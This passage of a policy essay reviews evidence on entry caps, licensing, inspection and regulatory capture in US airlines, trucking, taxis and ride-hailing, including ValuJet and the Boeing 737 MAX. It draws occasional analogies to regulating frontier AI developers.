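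The Board also protected weaker airlines inside the system. It tended to give them attractive routes, and it let those in serious trouble merge with stronger airlines, so certificated passenger airlines almost never failed. Companies are unlikely to fear losing their licences under a regulator that behaves this way.

The Board did not regulate airlines that flew only within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and, from 1971, Southwest in Texas charged much less than the Board's airlines for similar distances. In *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), GAO estimated that travellers could have saved more than $1 billion a year between 1969 and 1974 if the regulated airlines had operated like less regulated ones. Some of the difference may have come from California's mild weather and busy routes, which make an airline cheaper to run.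 Even so, the evidence that entry controls raised prices is much clearer for airlines than for hospitals.

Airlines that couldn't compete on price spent money competing on service instead, so the high fares did not all become profit. As with hospitals, keeping rivals out didn't guarantee the protected companies large profits.

Some established airlines survived the removal of entry controls. The three largest US airlines today, American, Delta and United, all received their certificates under the 1938 law.

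### Accidents before and after 1978

Flying became much safer after deregulation. On domestic jets, a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight fell from one in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to one in 7.4 million in 1979–86, according to figures that Rose (1991) reviews in *Fear of Flying?*.

The fall in accident rates after deregulation doesn't show that deregulation was harmless, because flying had been getting safer for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved. If, for example, the accident rate fell by 50% without the Board but would have fallen by 70% with it, deregulation caused accidents. Rose therefore estimated the trend from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to that trend, with no statistically significant departure, though those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it.

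The comparison gets less reliable as the years pass. By 1999 the accident rate had been roughly constant for two decades, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999). The big safety gains of the 1960s and 1970s came largely from new technology, and nobody could expect them to continue forever, so the plateau does not by itself show that deregulation slowed progress.

The causes of accidents provide a better check. An airline that cut corners would probably spend less on maintenance and hire less experienced pilots, so more of its accidents should come from broken equipment and pilot error. Rose describes a study in which Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by the event that started each one. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' total accident rate fell by 54%, while accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. Kennet followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines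 waited longer between repair shop visits after deregulation. The engines were no more likely to shut down, so the airlines seem to have skipped some maintenance safely.

Commuter airlines were a more serious worry, because they replaced jets in many small towns and had more than three times the trunk airlines' death rate per passenger boarding. But the commuter airlines that took over these routes were mostly the larger, safer ones, and they made fewer stops. Oster and Zorn's figures for 60 such routes imply 0.87 deaths per million trips on the large commuter airlines and 0.60 on jets. They estimated 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million trips for driving the same routes.

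The commuter airlines also show that conduct rules can improve safety. In 1978 the FAA raised its requirements for their pilots, training and maintenance and, for the first time, listed the equipment that each plane had to carry. The death rate per passenger boarding more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the causes that the new rules addressed.

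Cheaper flights also saved lives on the roads. McKenzie and Warner estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. Rose considers this implausibly large, since it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But even a fifth of that estimate would be more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the preceding decade. So the Board's high fares probably made travel as a whole more dangerous, whatever their effect on the safety of flying.

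### Profits and accidents

Critics of deregulation argued that price wars would leave airlines unable to afford adequate safety precautions. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes one critic, the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had harmed safety. The critics' argument resembles the banking model in which protected profits give a company more to lose.

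The best test is *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), which followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience and industry-wide conditions. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

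Rose's basic estimate of the link between higher profits and fewer accidents falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it harder to attribute the link to some airlines simply having good managers who both earn profits and prevent accidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, possibly because the FAA watches them more closely or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year.

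Rose's result gives the protected-profit argument some support but does little to justify a cap. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by 7.6 points, the estimate implies about 8% more accidents, in a period when the accident rate more than halved. Rose wrote that the finding "does not argue for or against economic deregulation" and suggested using it to decide where to send inspectors. The data also don't show why profits matter. An airline might skip maintenance because it has run out of cash, in which case a loan would solve the problem as well as a monopoly would.

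In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, Madsen's university. Airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving on safety could be enough to meet the target. If that's right, steady, protected profits wouldn't necessarily make a company careful.

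Passengers add only a little discipline. Borenstein and Zimmerman, cited in Rose's review, found that an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3%, or about $12 million in 1990 prices, on the first trading day after a fatal crash with passengers on board. Before deregulation, crashes had virtually no effect on the airline's passenger traffic. Afterwards, an airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. Competition may therefore have led passengers to punish unsafe airlines slightly more, but the post-deregulation estimate rests on 13 accidents and is barely significant.

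### Were the new airlines more dangerous?

The average can hide a higher risk of death on new airlines. In *Airline Safety* (1989), Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins compared established airlines with the new jet airlines that appeared after 1978. As Rose reports their figures, a passenger's chance of dying on a flight in 1979–86 was one in 11.8 million on an established airline and one in 870,000 on a new one.

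Barnett and Higgins concluded that new airlines had cut recent progress in jet safety by nearly half. This is true of flights per death, which rose by 4.9 million (from 2.5 to 7.4 million) when it would have risen by 9.3 million without the new airlines. But passengers care about the risk of dying, which fell by 66% instead of 79%. The difference is smaller than "nearly half" suggests because, on these figures, the new airlines made only about 5% of flights.

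Only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, with one fatal crash each. Three crashes is a small number, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain them. Even if everyone on board had died in all three, the figures imply that the new airlines made at most about 2.6 million flights. At the established airlines' rate, that many flights would produce about 0.2 crashes of that severity.

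Kanafani and Keeler (1989) found more reassuring results when they compared all accidents, fatal or not, from 1982 to 1985. Knowing whether an airline was new did not significantly improve their predictions of accidents, and new airlines did as well as the others in FAA inspections. But accident rates varied so much among the 25 new airlines that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Evans, using a larger sample, estimated that new airlines had less than half the accident rate of comparable established ones, and suggested that closer FAA monitoring might explain the difference.

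These studies disagree mostly because some count all accidents, most of which kill nobody, and others count only fatal ones. New airlines look about as safe as established airlines in total accidents, but less safe in fatal ones. Oster and Zorn found both patterns in the same data, with 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures among the newer jet airlines, compared with 0.22 among the established ones. Inexperience could explain this, since Rose's study of the 35 airlines found that experience had little effect on total accidents but a strong effect on fatal ones.

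The accident rate for new airlines also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airways had flown charters for years before it began scheduled services, yet most studies treat it as new. It had two accidents in 1981–85 and so few flights that its rate was 51 accidents per million departures. Oster (2012) concluded that the small numbers make the new airlines' effect on safety hard to judge, but that it was not large.

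A decade later, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) examined a different group, all the scheduled airlines that reported data between 1990 and 1994. It counted an airline as new for its first five years. An incident is an event, such as an engine malfunction, that could affect safety but isn't serious enough to be an accident.

| Per 100,000 departures | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuter airlines | Established commuter airlines |
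|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The accident rate for new large airlines is high but implies only four accidents. Incidents and enforcement actions are more numerous and also point to a problem among these airlines. The FAA inspected them about three times as often per departure as established ones, so it had more chances to find violations. But that still works out to about 1.3 enforcement actions per 100 inspections of new large airlines, compared with 0.5 for established ones.

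Safety problems were concentrated in a few companies. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, so a ban on newcomers would have kept out many airlines with clean records. The large newcomers' incident rate more than tripled between their first and second years, and FAA officials suspected that fleets were growing faster than the companies could train staff and maintain aircraft.

Even the new airlines of the 1980s were safe by most standards. By Barnett and Higgins's figures, someone who took one of their flights every day would have flown for about 2,400 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

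### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. On 11 May 1996 one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had sent old oxygen generators as cargo without the safety caps that would have stopped them from going off and producing great heat.

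The FAA had plenty of warning about ValuJet. An inspection in October 1994 found 35 violations, and another a year later found 58. The airline paid an $8,500 fine for flying one plane more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line and another with broken cargo door locks. Its incident rate was 40% above average, yet up to the end of 1994 the FAA had inspected it only about a third as often as new large airlines in general.

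Staff at the FAA's local office knew they were falling behind. According to the *ValuJet592 Accident Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, the office's manager asked for more inspectors. The manager got none because headquarters' staffing formula did not account for an airline's growth and suggested that the office might already be overstaffed. In 1995 ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month. To test them all, the inspector in charge of its flight operations, who had one assistant, borrowed staff from other units. The inspector later testified, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed."

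On 14 February 1996 a report at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to qualify for its certificate again. Staff told the local office about the main concerns, but the office did not see the report itself until after the crash. In February the FAA also began a special 120-day inspection of ValuJet. It wrote the airline's existing aircraft and airports into its operating terms, apparently so that ValuJet could no longer add to them freely.

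FAA staff had carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet by the day of the crash, but none of the inspectors responsible for the airline's maintenance had ever completed an inspection of SabreTech. One started an inspection in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with another problem. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who was also responsible for 20 other repair businesses, an airline with 24 aircraft and several smaller operators. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of safety if inspectors don't visit the places where the dangerous work happens.

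The ValuJet crash is weaker evidence for limiting entry than it first appears. The NTSB blamed SabreTech's packing, ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractors and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The FAA's failure left a gap in the rules for every airline. The NTSB had recommended the equipment in 1988 and found that the flight would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed that recommendation. A cap on new airlines would have kept ValuJet out, but established airlines would still have carried passengers on planes without this protection.

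In June 1996 ValuJet, which had 51 aircraft, agreed to stop flying until the FAA was satisfied that it was fit. The FAA returned the airline's certificate in August, and ValuJet restarted on 30 September with up to nine aircraft and permission to add six more within days. Travellers had many other airlines, so grounding this one did limited damage to anyone else.

### A safety licence with no cap

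Every new American airline still has to pass the Department of Transportation's fitness test. The FAA also reviews the airline's manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff in several stages before issuing an operating certificate. Neither agency considers whether the country already has enough airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airline in four decades, but GAO counted 29 new large airlines and 50 new commuter airlines flying between 1990 and 1994.

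Some evidence suggests that the department's test is useful. Air taxis have to register with the department but don't have to pass the test. GAO looked at air taxi companies that had lost their FAA certificates and found that money troubles and a poor attitude to the rules had contributed to some of the violations. But it looked at only a few companies, all of which had already lost their certificates, so it could not say how many the test would have stopped.

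The FAA can change, suspend or revoke a certificate after issuing it. But of the 2,286 enforcement cases against scheduled airlines that began in 1993 and had been decided by the time of GAO's review, about two-thirds ended in a warning or similar step, and only 18 ended in revocation.

ValuJet's history suggests that the initial test matters less than what follows. The airline passed it with two aircraft, and the FAA had no good way to check whether the same managers could run 47. A certificate for a set number of aircraft, with a new examination before each large expansion, would have addressed this without keeping new airlines out of the market. ValuJet's restart with a small fleet worked much the same way. A licence for AI developers could likewise cover models up to a certain level of capability and require another examination before the company exceeded it.

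After the 1996 ValuJet crash, the FAA set up a national team to help examine new airlines and monitor their first year, according to GAO. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) found that nine years after the crash, the FAA's newer inspection system still covered only 16 airlines, and that 99 other passenger airlines, which had carried about 200 million people the year before, were still inspected using older methods.

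The FAA certificate is a much closer model for most proposed AI licences than the Board's route controls were. But aviation regulators have advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They can check an airline's maintenance against procedures that engineers have refined over decades, and they had 201 accidents to study in the five years GAO covered. An AI regulator would have to judge whether a company could prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Even with their advantages, aviation regulators can approve something dangerous, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

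## Entry controls and safety on the road: trucks and taxis

Road regulators oversee hundreds of thousands of trucking companies, many with a single truck, and taxi drivers who mostly work alone, while aviation inspectors oversee a limited number of airlines. American governments limited entry to both trucking and taxi driving for much of the twentieth century. Congress eased the limits on trucking in 1980, and from about 2012 Uber and its rivals let people carry passengers without a taxi permit. If limits on numbers had made the roads much safer, crash rates should have risen after these changes.

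### The need test for trucks

Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935. The railways were losing business to trucks and had lobbied for the law, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Companies already in business could get a certificate by documenting their past service. Newcomers had to pass the need test, and existing carriers could protest their applications, much as hospitals can oppose a new clinic.

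Between 1940 and 1980, newcomers almost never won against a protest. The commission would reject a newcomer if an existing carrier said it wanted to provide the proposed service, even if nobody was offering that service yet. Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers* describes a 1945 case in which a court upheld a protest against an applicant that had already provided service for seven and a half years. Protesters had sometimes lost in the early years. Hillier's *Carriers* reports that in 1939 the commission approved a coast-to-coast bus service over the objections of existing bus lines, whose traffic had grown while the applicant was operating.

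The commission still approved most applications, but the approval rate alone is a poor guide to how open the industry was. Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, put the rate at more than 75% by the late 1970s and noted that the new rights were often narrow. For example, a company allowed to carry tiles from one city to another often had no right to carry anything on the way back.

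States also limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler found that in the early 1930s the limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks, and where the roads were better. There is a sound engineering reason for the link with road quality, because better roads can bear heavier trucks, but the other two patterns suggest that farmers and railways influenced the limits. A weight limit is a conduct rule that applies to every truck, so an industry can apparently use conduct rules, as well as entry controls, to hold back its competitors.

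### What permission was worth

To enter a new market, a company usually had to buy another carrier's operating rights, meaning its permission to carry certain goods on certain routes. Associated Transport valued its rights at $976,000 in its accounts but sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. Rights usually cost 15% to 20% of the annual revenue they produced. In 43 sales between 1967 and 1971, the sellers received five times what they had paid about ten years earlier, a gain of roughly 13% a year after inflation.

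In a late-1970s magazine article, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, the economist Milton Kafoglis argued that truckers would not pay such sums unless the rights let them earn more than a competitive market would. The commission replied that the rights could not make trucking more expensive because it ignored their value when it set rates, but this doesn't explain why anyone paid for them.

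Kamerschen and Paul had better objections, which are good reasons not to treat the price of a right as an exact measure of monopoly profit. Some of Associated Transport's rights attracted no bids, so the famous auction price was a misleading guide to what rights were generally worth. A route could also be worth a lot to one company because it filled a gap in its network. And trucking was riskier than most industries, so investors needed higher returns.

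The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 kept the certificate but moved the burden of proof to the protesters and limited who could protest (Moore, 1982, *Deregulation and Re-Regulation of Transportation*). The number of licensed carriers more than doubled to over 40,000 by 1990, and the value of operating rights fell almost to zero. In its annual report, the Interstate Commerce Commission (1980) counted 29 applications a month to buy, lease or merge trucking businesses before the Act and 14 a month just after it. Routes were as useful after 1980 as before, but nobody had to buy permission to run them, so companies had evidently been paying mostly for the scarcity of operating rights.

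Customers had also been paying for trucking regulation. Regulated rates for cooked poultry were nearly 50% higher than unregulated rates for fresh poultry, although the two are similar to carry. Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% between 1977 and 1982, after adjusting for inflation, but deregulation probably doesn't explain the whole fall because the economy was weak for part of that time.

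The companies that lost most in 1980 were not necessarily the ones that had gained from the controls. A company that bought rights in 1976 had paid the previous owner for years of protection that never came. Even if it had earned only an ordinary profit on its investment, it had a strong reason to fight deregulation, as the American Trucking Associations did. If governments let AI companies sell their licences, later owners would have the same reason to defend the limit on the number of licences.

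### What drivers lost

Truck drivers had shared in the profits that regulation protected. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers earned 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30% more afterwards. Non-union drivers' pay hardly responded to deregulation, while union drivers lost between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year in total.

Many drivers also lost their union jobs or never got one. Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, found that the union share of drivers in the formerly regulated part of the industry fell from about 60% in the 1970s to about 25% by 1990. When Hirsch followed drivers over time, the union wage premium was much smaller than in a simple comparison of union and non-union drivers. Union companies may have hired people who would have earned more anywhere, perhaps because they were better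 drivers.

These wages matter for safety because a driver with an unusually good job has a lot to lose by crashing a truck or breaking the rules. So the argument that a valuable licence makes a company careful could also apply to its employees.

### Crashes after 1980

Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* describes critics' fear that competition would make trucking companies economise on safety. The labour economist Michael Belzer is the best-known proponent of a related argument about pay. Companies usually pay long-distance drivers by the mile, so a driver whose rate falls has to drive further to earn the same money. A driver who covers 2,000 miles a week at 30 cents a mile earns $600. If the rate falls to 27 cents, the driver has to cover another 222 miles to earn that much, which takes more than four hours at 50 miles an hour. Some drivers will find the time by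 sleeping less, and others will drive faster.

The number of accidents involving heavy trucks rose in the first half of the 1980s, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the trucks drove. Deregulation lowered prices, which encouraged companies to send more freight by road, but it also shortened trips by ending rules that forced trucks to take roundabout routes. Under those rules, a carrier with rights from Cleveland to Buffalo that bought rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, a trip of about 400 miles instead of about 130 by the direct road. Even if competition had doubled the risk of a crash on each mile, the direct trip would have been safer.

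Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, pointed out that earlier researchers had looked only at whether lower rates reduced safety spending. Using accident data, they estimated a model that also included the end of route restrictions and the change in companies' total mileage. They concluded that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer.

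This evidence is useful but weaker than the airline research. Most people who die in truck crashes are outside the truck, so truck deaths also depend on how other people drive, and states were cracking down on drunk driving in the same decade. Besides opening entry, the 1980 Act introduced minimum insurance, which has been $750,000 for most carriers of ordinary freight since the mid-1980s. If the insurance requirement prevented some accidents, it could have hidden a small increase in accidents caused by competition.

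Belzer's argument can be right even if opening entry did not make the roads more dangerous on average, because low pay might cause crashes at some companies while shorter routes prevented them at others. Corsi (2012) assumes that deregulation did not directly increase the risk, and examines whether unprofitable companies, owner-drivers who break the hours rules, and new carriers have worse safety records. If low pay is the problem, a need test is an expensive remedy, because customers pay higher rates to every protected company and only part of the money reaches drivers. Requiring companies to pay for the hours drivers spend waiting to load would address low pay more directly.

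### Letting carriers start before the audit

A company that wants to run trucks between states must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. If it carries other people's goods, it must also prove that it has insurance. It can then start work. The agency monitors it for 18 months, and an auditor normally examines it within the first year. The auditor checks basics such as whether the company's drivers have valid licences and whether it tests them for drugs and keeps records of their hours. A company that fails must correct the problems or lose its registration.

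This makes entry cheap, but the agency finds out whether a company is competent only after its trucks are on the road. The danger depends on how much less safe new carriers are than established ones, which Corsi still listed among the "continuing issues" more than 30 years after deregulation. New carriers might have more crashes while they learn, as new airlines seem to have had.

An auditor can learn little from a new company's crash record. Suppose trucks cause 40 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and a company's five trucks drive 100,000 miles each in their first year. The company should expect 0.2 injury crashes, so it will probably have none. Even a company three times as dangerous would have about a 55% chance of having none. The auditor therefore has to look at how the company works, mostly through its records, which a dishonest company can falsify. A company that regulators have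 shut down may also try to register again under a new name.

Auditing trucking companies after entry is reasonable because one bad company can do only limited harm in a year. A frontier AI developer might do far more harm before its first audit. There are also few enough frontier developers for a regulator to examine each one before its first large training run, which would be impractical with hundreds of thousands of trucking companies.

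### The electronic logging mandate

Tired truck drivers cause accidents, so federal rules limit their hours. For decades drivers recorded those hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. From 18 December 2017 the government required nearly all long-distance trucks to carry electronic devices that record when the truck is moving. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

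Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally reportable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, and the researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group for smaller carriers, most of which waited for the deadline. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that, among companies with one truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have increased.

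Enforcement affected compliance with the hours rules. According to Supply Chain Dive's report on an early version of the research, inspectors found hours violations in 6% of inspections before the mandate, 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement.

Drivers probably sped up because they could no longer hide extra hours. The rules generally allow 11 hours of driving before a long break. A driver with a paper log could record 11 hours while driving for 12, and cover 720 miles at 60 miles an hour. If an electronic device records the hours, the same driver has to average more than 65 miles an hour to cover that distance in 11 hours. This gives Belzer's argument some support, since drivers would have less reason to hurry if companies paid them by the hour.

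The crash results are weaker evidence against the mandate than they look. More than 4,000 people a year die in American crashes involving large trucks, so the 26 lives officials hoped to save would be well under 1% of the total. A study covering less than a year of the new rule could easily miss a change that small. Eight large companies are also an imperfect comparison for thousands of owner-drivers. The increase in speeding is harder to dismiss, because unsafe driving is much more strongly linked to fatal truck crashes than fatigue is.

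A rule on AI testing could go wrong in a similar way. If a regulator measured only how often a model helped with biological weapons, a short-staffed developer might neglect protecting the model from theft. The regulator would have to check both, just as the police could have watched truckers' speed more closely once trucks had the devices.

### Taxi medallions

New York has limited the number of its yellow cabs since 1937. Each cab needs a medallion, which its owner can sell or rent out. There were about 13,500 medallions in the early 2010s, and some sold for more than $1 million in 2013 and 2014. Easy loans had inflated the price, but a permit to run one car could never have cost nearly that much without the cap. After Uber and Lyft arrived, prices fell below $200,000 within a few years. Many drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion then owed more than it was worth, much like the truckers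 who bought operating rights just before 1980.

A medallion could in theory make its owner careful, since the city could take away a valuable asset. But many New York drivers rented medallions by the shift, so they had no stake in the investment that the cap protected. The city also licenses drivers and inspects cabs separately, so it could keep both checks if it abolished the cap.

Uber and Lyft let drivers into the business outside the cap, which makes them a partial test of it. But they also screen their own drivers, raise prices when demand is high and make it easier to find a car late at night. Any of these changes could explain a rise or fall in traffic deaths after the companies arrived.

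### Ride-hailing and traffic deaths

The two most prominent studies reach opposite conclusions. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) found that traffic deaths rose when ride-hailing arrived in a city. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) found that traffic deaths fell as people took more Uber trips.

| | Barrios and colleagues | Anderson and Davis |
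|---|---|---|
| Measure of ride-hailing | The date when Uber or Lyft launched | The number of Uber trips each month |
| Places | 2,970 towns and cities, of which 1,199 got the service by the end of 2016 | About 37,000 neighbourhoods, none in New York or Seattle |
| All traffic deaths | About 3% more | 4.0% fewer |
| Deaths in crashes involving alcohol | No fall, and possibly a small rise | 6.1% fewer |

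Either result is plausible. Ride-hailing puts more cars on the road, because drivers travel between passengers and many passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. Barrios and colleagues cite figures from New York in which a driver covers 3.5 miles without a passenger for every 5.1 miles with one. They also cite a survey in which only 39% of respondents said they would have used a car without ride-hailing. On those figures, 100 rides of 5.1 miles would add about 860 miles of driving and replace only about 200.

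But ride-hailing also replaces some drunk drivers with sober ones. Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) cites an estimate that a legally drunk driver is 13 times as dangerous as a sober one. If risk rises in proportion to miles driven, the 100 rides would leave total risk unchanged if about 11 of them replaced a trip by a drunk driver. That seems possible on a Saturday night but very unlikely on a Tuesday afternoon, so ride-hailing could raise or lower risk overall.

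Anderson and Davis blame much of the disagreement on the use of launch dates, which they show are a poor measure of ride-hailing. Launch dates don't distinguish a city with a handful of Uber drivers from one with thousands, and they explain less than 3% of the variation in how much people in different neighbourhoods used the service. When Anderson and Davis used launch dates, none of their eight estimates was statistically significant. They found clear effects only when they used the data on trips.

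But launch dates can't be the whole explanation, because Barrios and colleagues also measured ride-hailing use by the frequency of Google searches for it, and still found more deaths where use was higher. Their results for alcohol depend partly on how they adjust for each city's earlier trend. Without that adjustment, they too found fewer deaths in crashes involving alcohol. The studies also cover different places. Barrios and colleagues found the largest increases in big cities where many people used public transport, and the trip data left out New York, the most obvious example.

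If extra traffic were killing many people, deaths should rise during the day as well as at night. Anderson and Davis found no change between 8 am and 5 pm, and a fall at night, when most drunk driving happens. Neighbourhoods that later adopted Uber also showed no unusual trend in alcohol-related deaths before the company existed. These results make Anderson and Davis's conclusion more convincing, at least for drunk driving.

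Their headline estimate is that Uber saved 494 lives in 2019, which they wrongly called 4.0% of all American traffic deaths. The country had about 34,000 traffic deaths a year in the period they studied, so 494 is only about 1.5%. The 4.0% seems to apply to the neighbourhoods in their sample. A later version, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprints, gives 5.4%, but only for areas where ride-hailing operates.

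Uber also decided which data to release to Anderson and Davis, who received no payment from the company. Uber and Lyft had refused to give Barrios and colleagues data on drivers and usage. When a company can choose who studies its safety record, other researchers can't easily check a favourable result. For the same reason, a regulator of AI developers would need a legal right to the developers' data.

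### The cap, the entry check and inspection

Nothing in this research shows that capping the number of trucking companies or taxis made the roads safer. The best case for a cap comes from Barrios and colleagues, because more traffic could cause more deaths even if every driver were competent. New York capped ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, but largely because of congestion and drivers' low incomes. Private cars add to traffic too, so a charge on all driving in busy areas would deal with traffic better than a limit on one kind of car.

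The evidence on fitness checks is thin. The trucking research doesn't isolate the value of examining a company before it starts operating. Ride-hailing changed how drivers were screened at the same time as it bypassed the cap on taxi numbers, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. In principle, economists still find it easy to distinguish safety requirements from limits on competition. In a 2014 survey that Barrios and colleagues cite, all 43 economists on a panel agreed that consumers would benefit if Uber could compete with taxis under the same safety and insurance requirements but without restrictions on prices or routes.

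Inspection has the clearest effect on behaviour, since truckers broke the hours rules much less often once a device recorded their hours and officials enforced the rule. It is still uncertain whether this prevented any crashes. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm that the device mandate had improved safety.

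## How regulators of conduct are captured

Inspection can change behaviour, as it did when officials enforced truckers' hours, but only if inspectors can recognise a problem and are willing to report it. Conduct rules remove one opportunity for capture, because existing companies can't use a hearing to keep a newcomer out. But a weak rule or a friendly inspector still saves companies money, however many rivals they have. Capture of a safety regulator can also lead to deaths, whereas the need test for airlines mainly cost passengers money.

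### How companies gain influence

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits that description. Lawmakers who know they do not understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies in question. This can distort a rule even if nobody is corrupt, because an official who hears only the company's account of a risk may sincerely come to believe it.

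Staff also move between government and industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing technology companies. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties. An official who hopes to work in industry has a reason not to offend future employers. But a strict ban on regulators hiring from industry would keep out many of the people who could spot a misleading safety report.

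Companies can also write the standards that bind them. California already lets developers design their own safety frameworks. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices as well as national and international ones, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. If the leading developers' practices become widely accepted, those developers would have written part of the legal standard. Some of these practices may be good, but developers are unlikely to adopt expensive ones voluntarily.

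Finally, a regulator may rely on inspectors whom the company employs or pays. Evidence on this comes from an aircraft manufacturer and several hundred Indian factories.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines began flying the 737 MAX, a redesigned version of Boeing's best-known airliner, in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on both planes. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a flight-control program that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

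The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them while they judged, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs met federal rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents several warnings that did not reach the FAA through them.

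In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this evidence, and the committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The next year, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to one sensor failing, but Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on a single sensor.

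In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the FAA granted the company's request to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing had no legal duty to share the test pilot's result, and the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore not have solved the whole problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

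FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787, so delegation does not explain everything. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture". The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but they relied heavily on Boeing's emails and records, so the account of what Boeing withheld is hard to dismiss as partisan. The "capture" label is more debatable, because FAA offices also communicated badly with one another and some of the mistakes could have happened at an agency that did not favour Boeing.

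An aircraft certificate is permission to sell a product, so it resembles release approval more than a pure conduct rule. But the manufacturer did not have to show that the aircraft was needed, and the weakness was in checking a design against technical standards, which a regulator of AI developers' conduct would also have to do.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the plane's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new representative, and a manager who interferes with a representative's work breaks the law. But Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not quickly replace so many engineers. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities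 for retaliation against its representatives but could still punish them through pay and the order of layoffs.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

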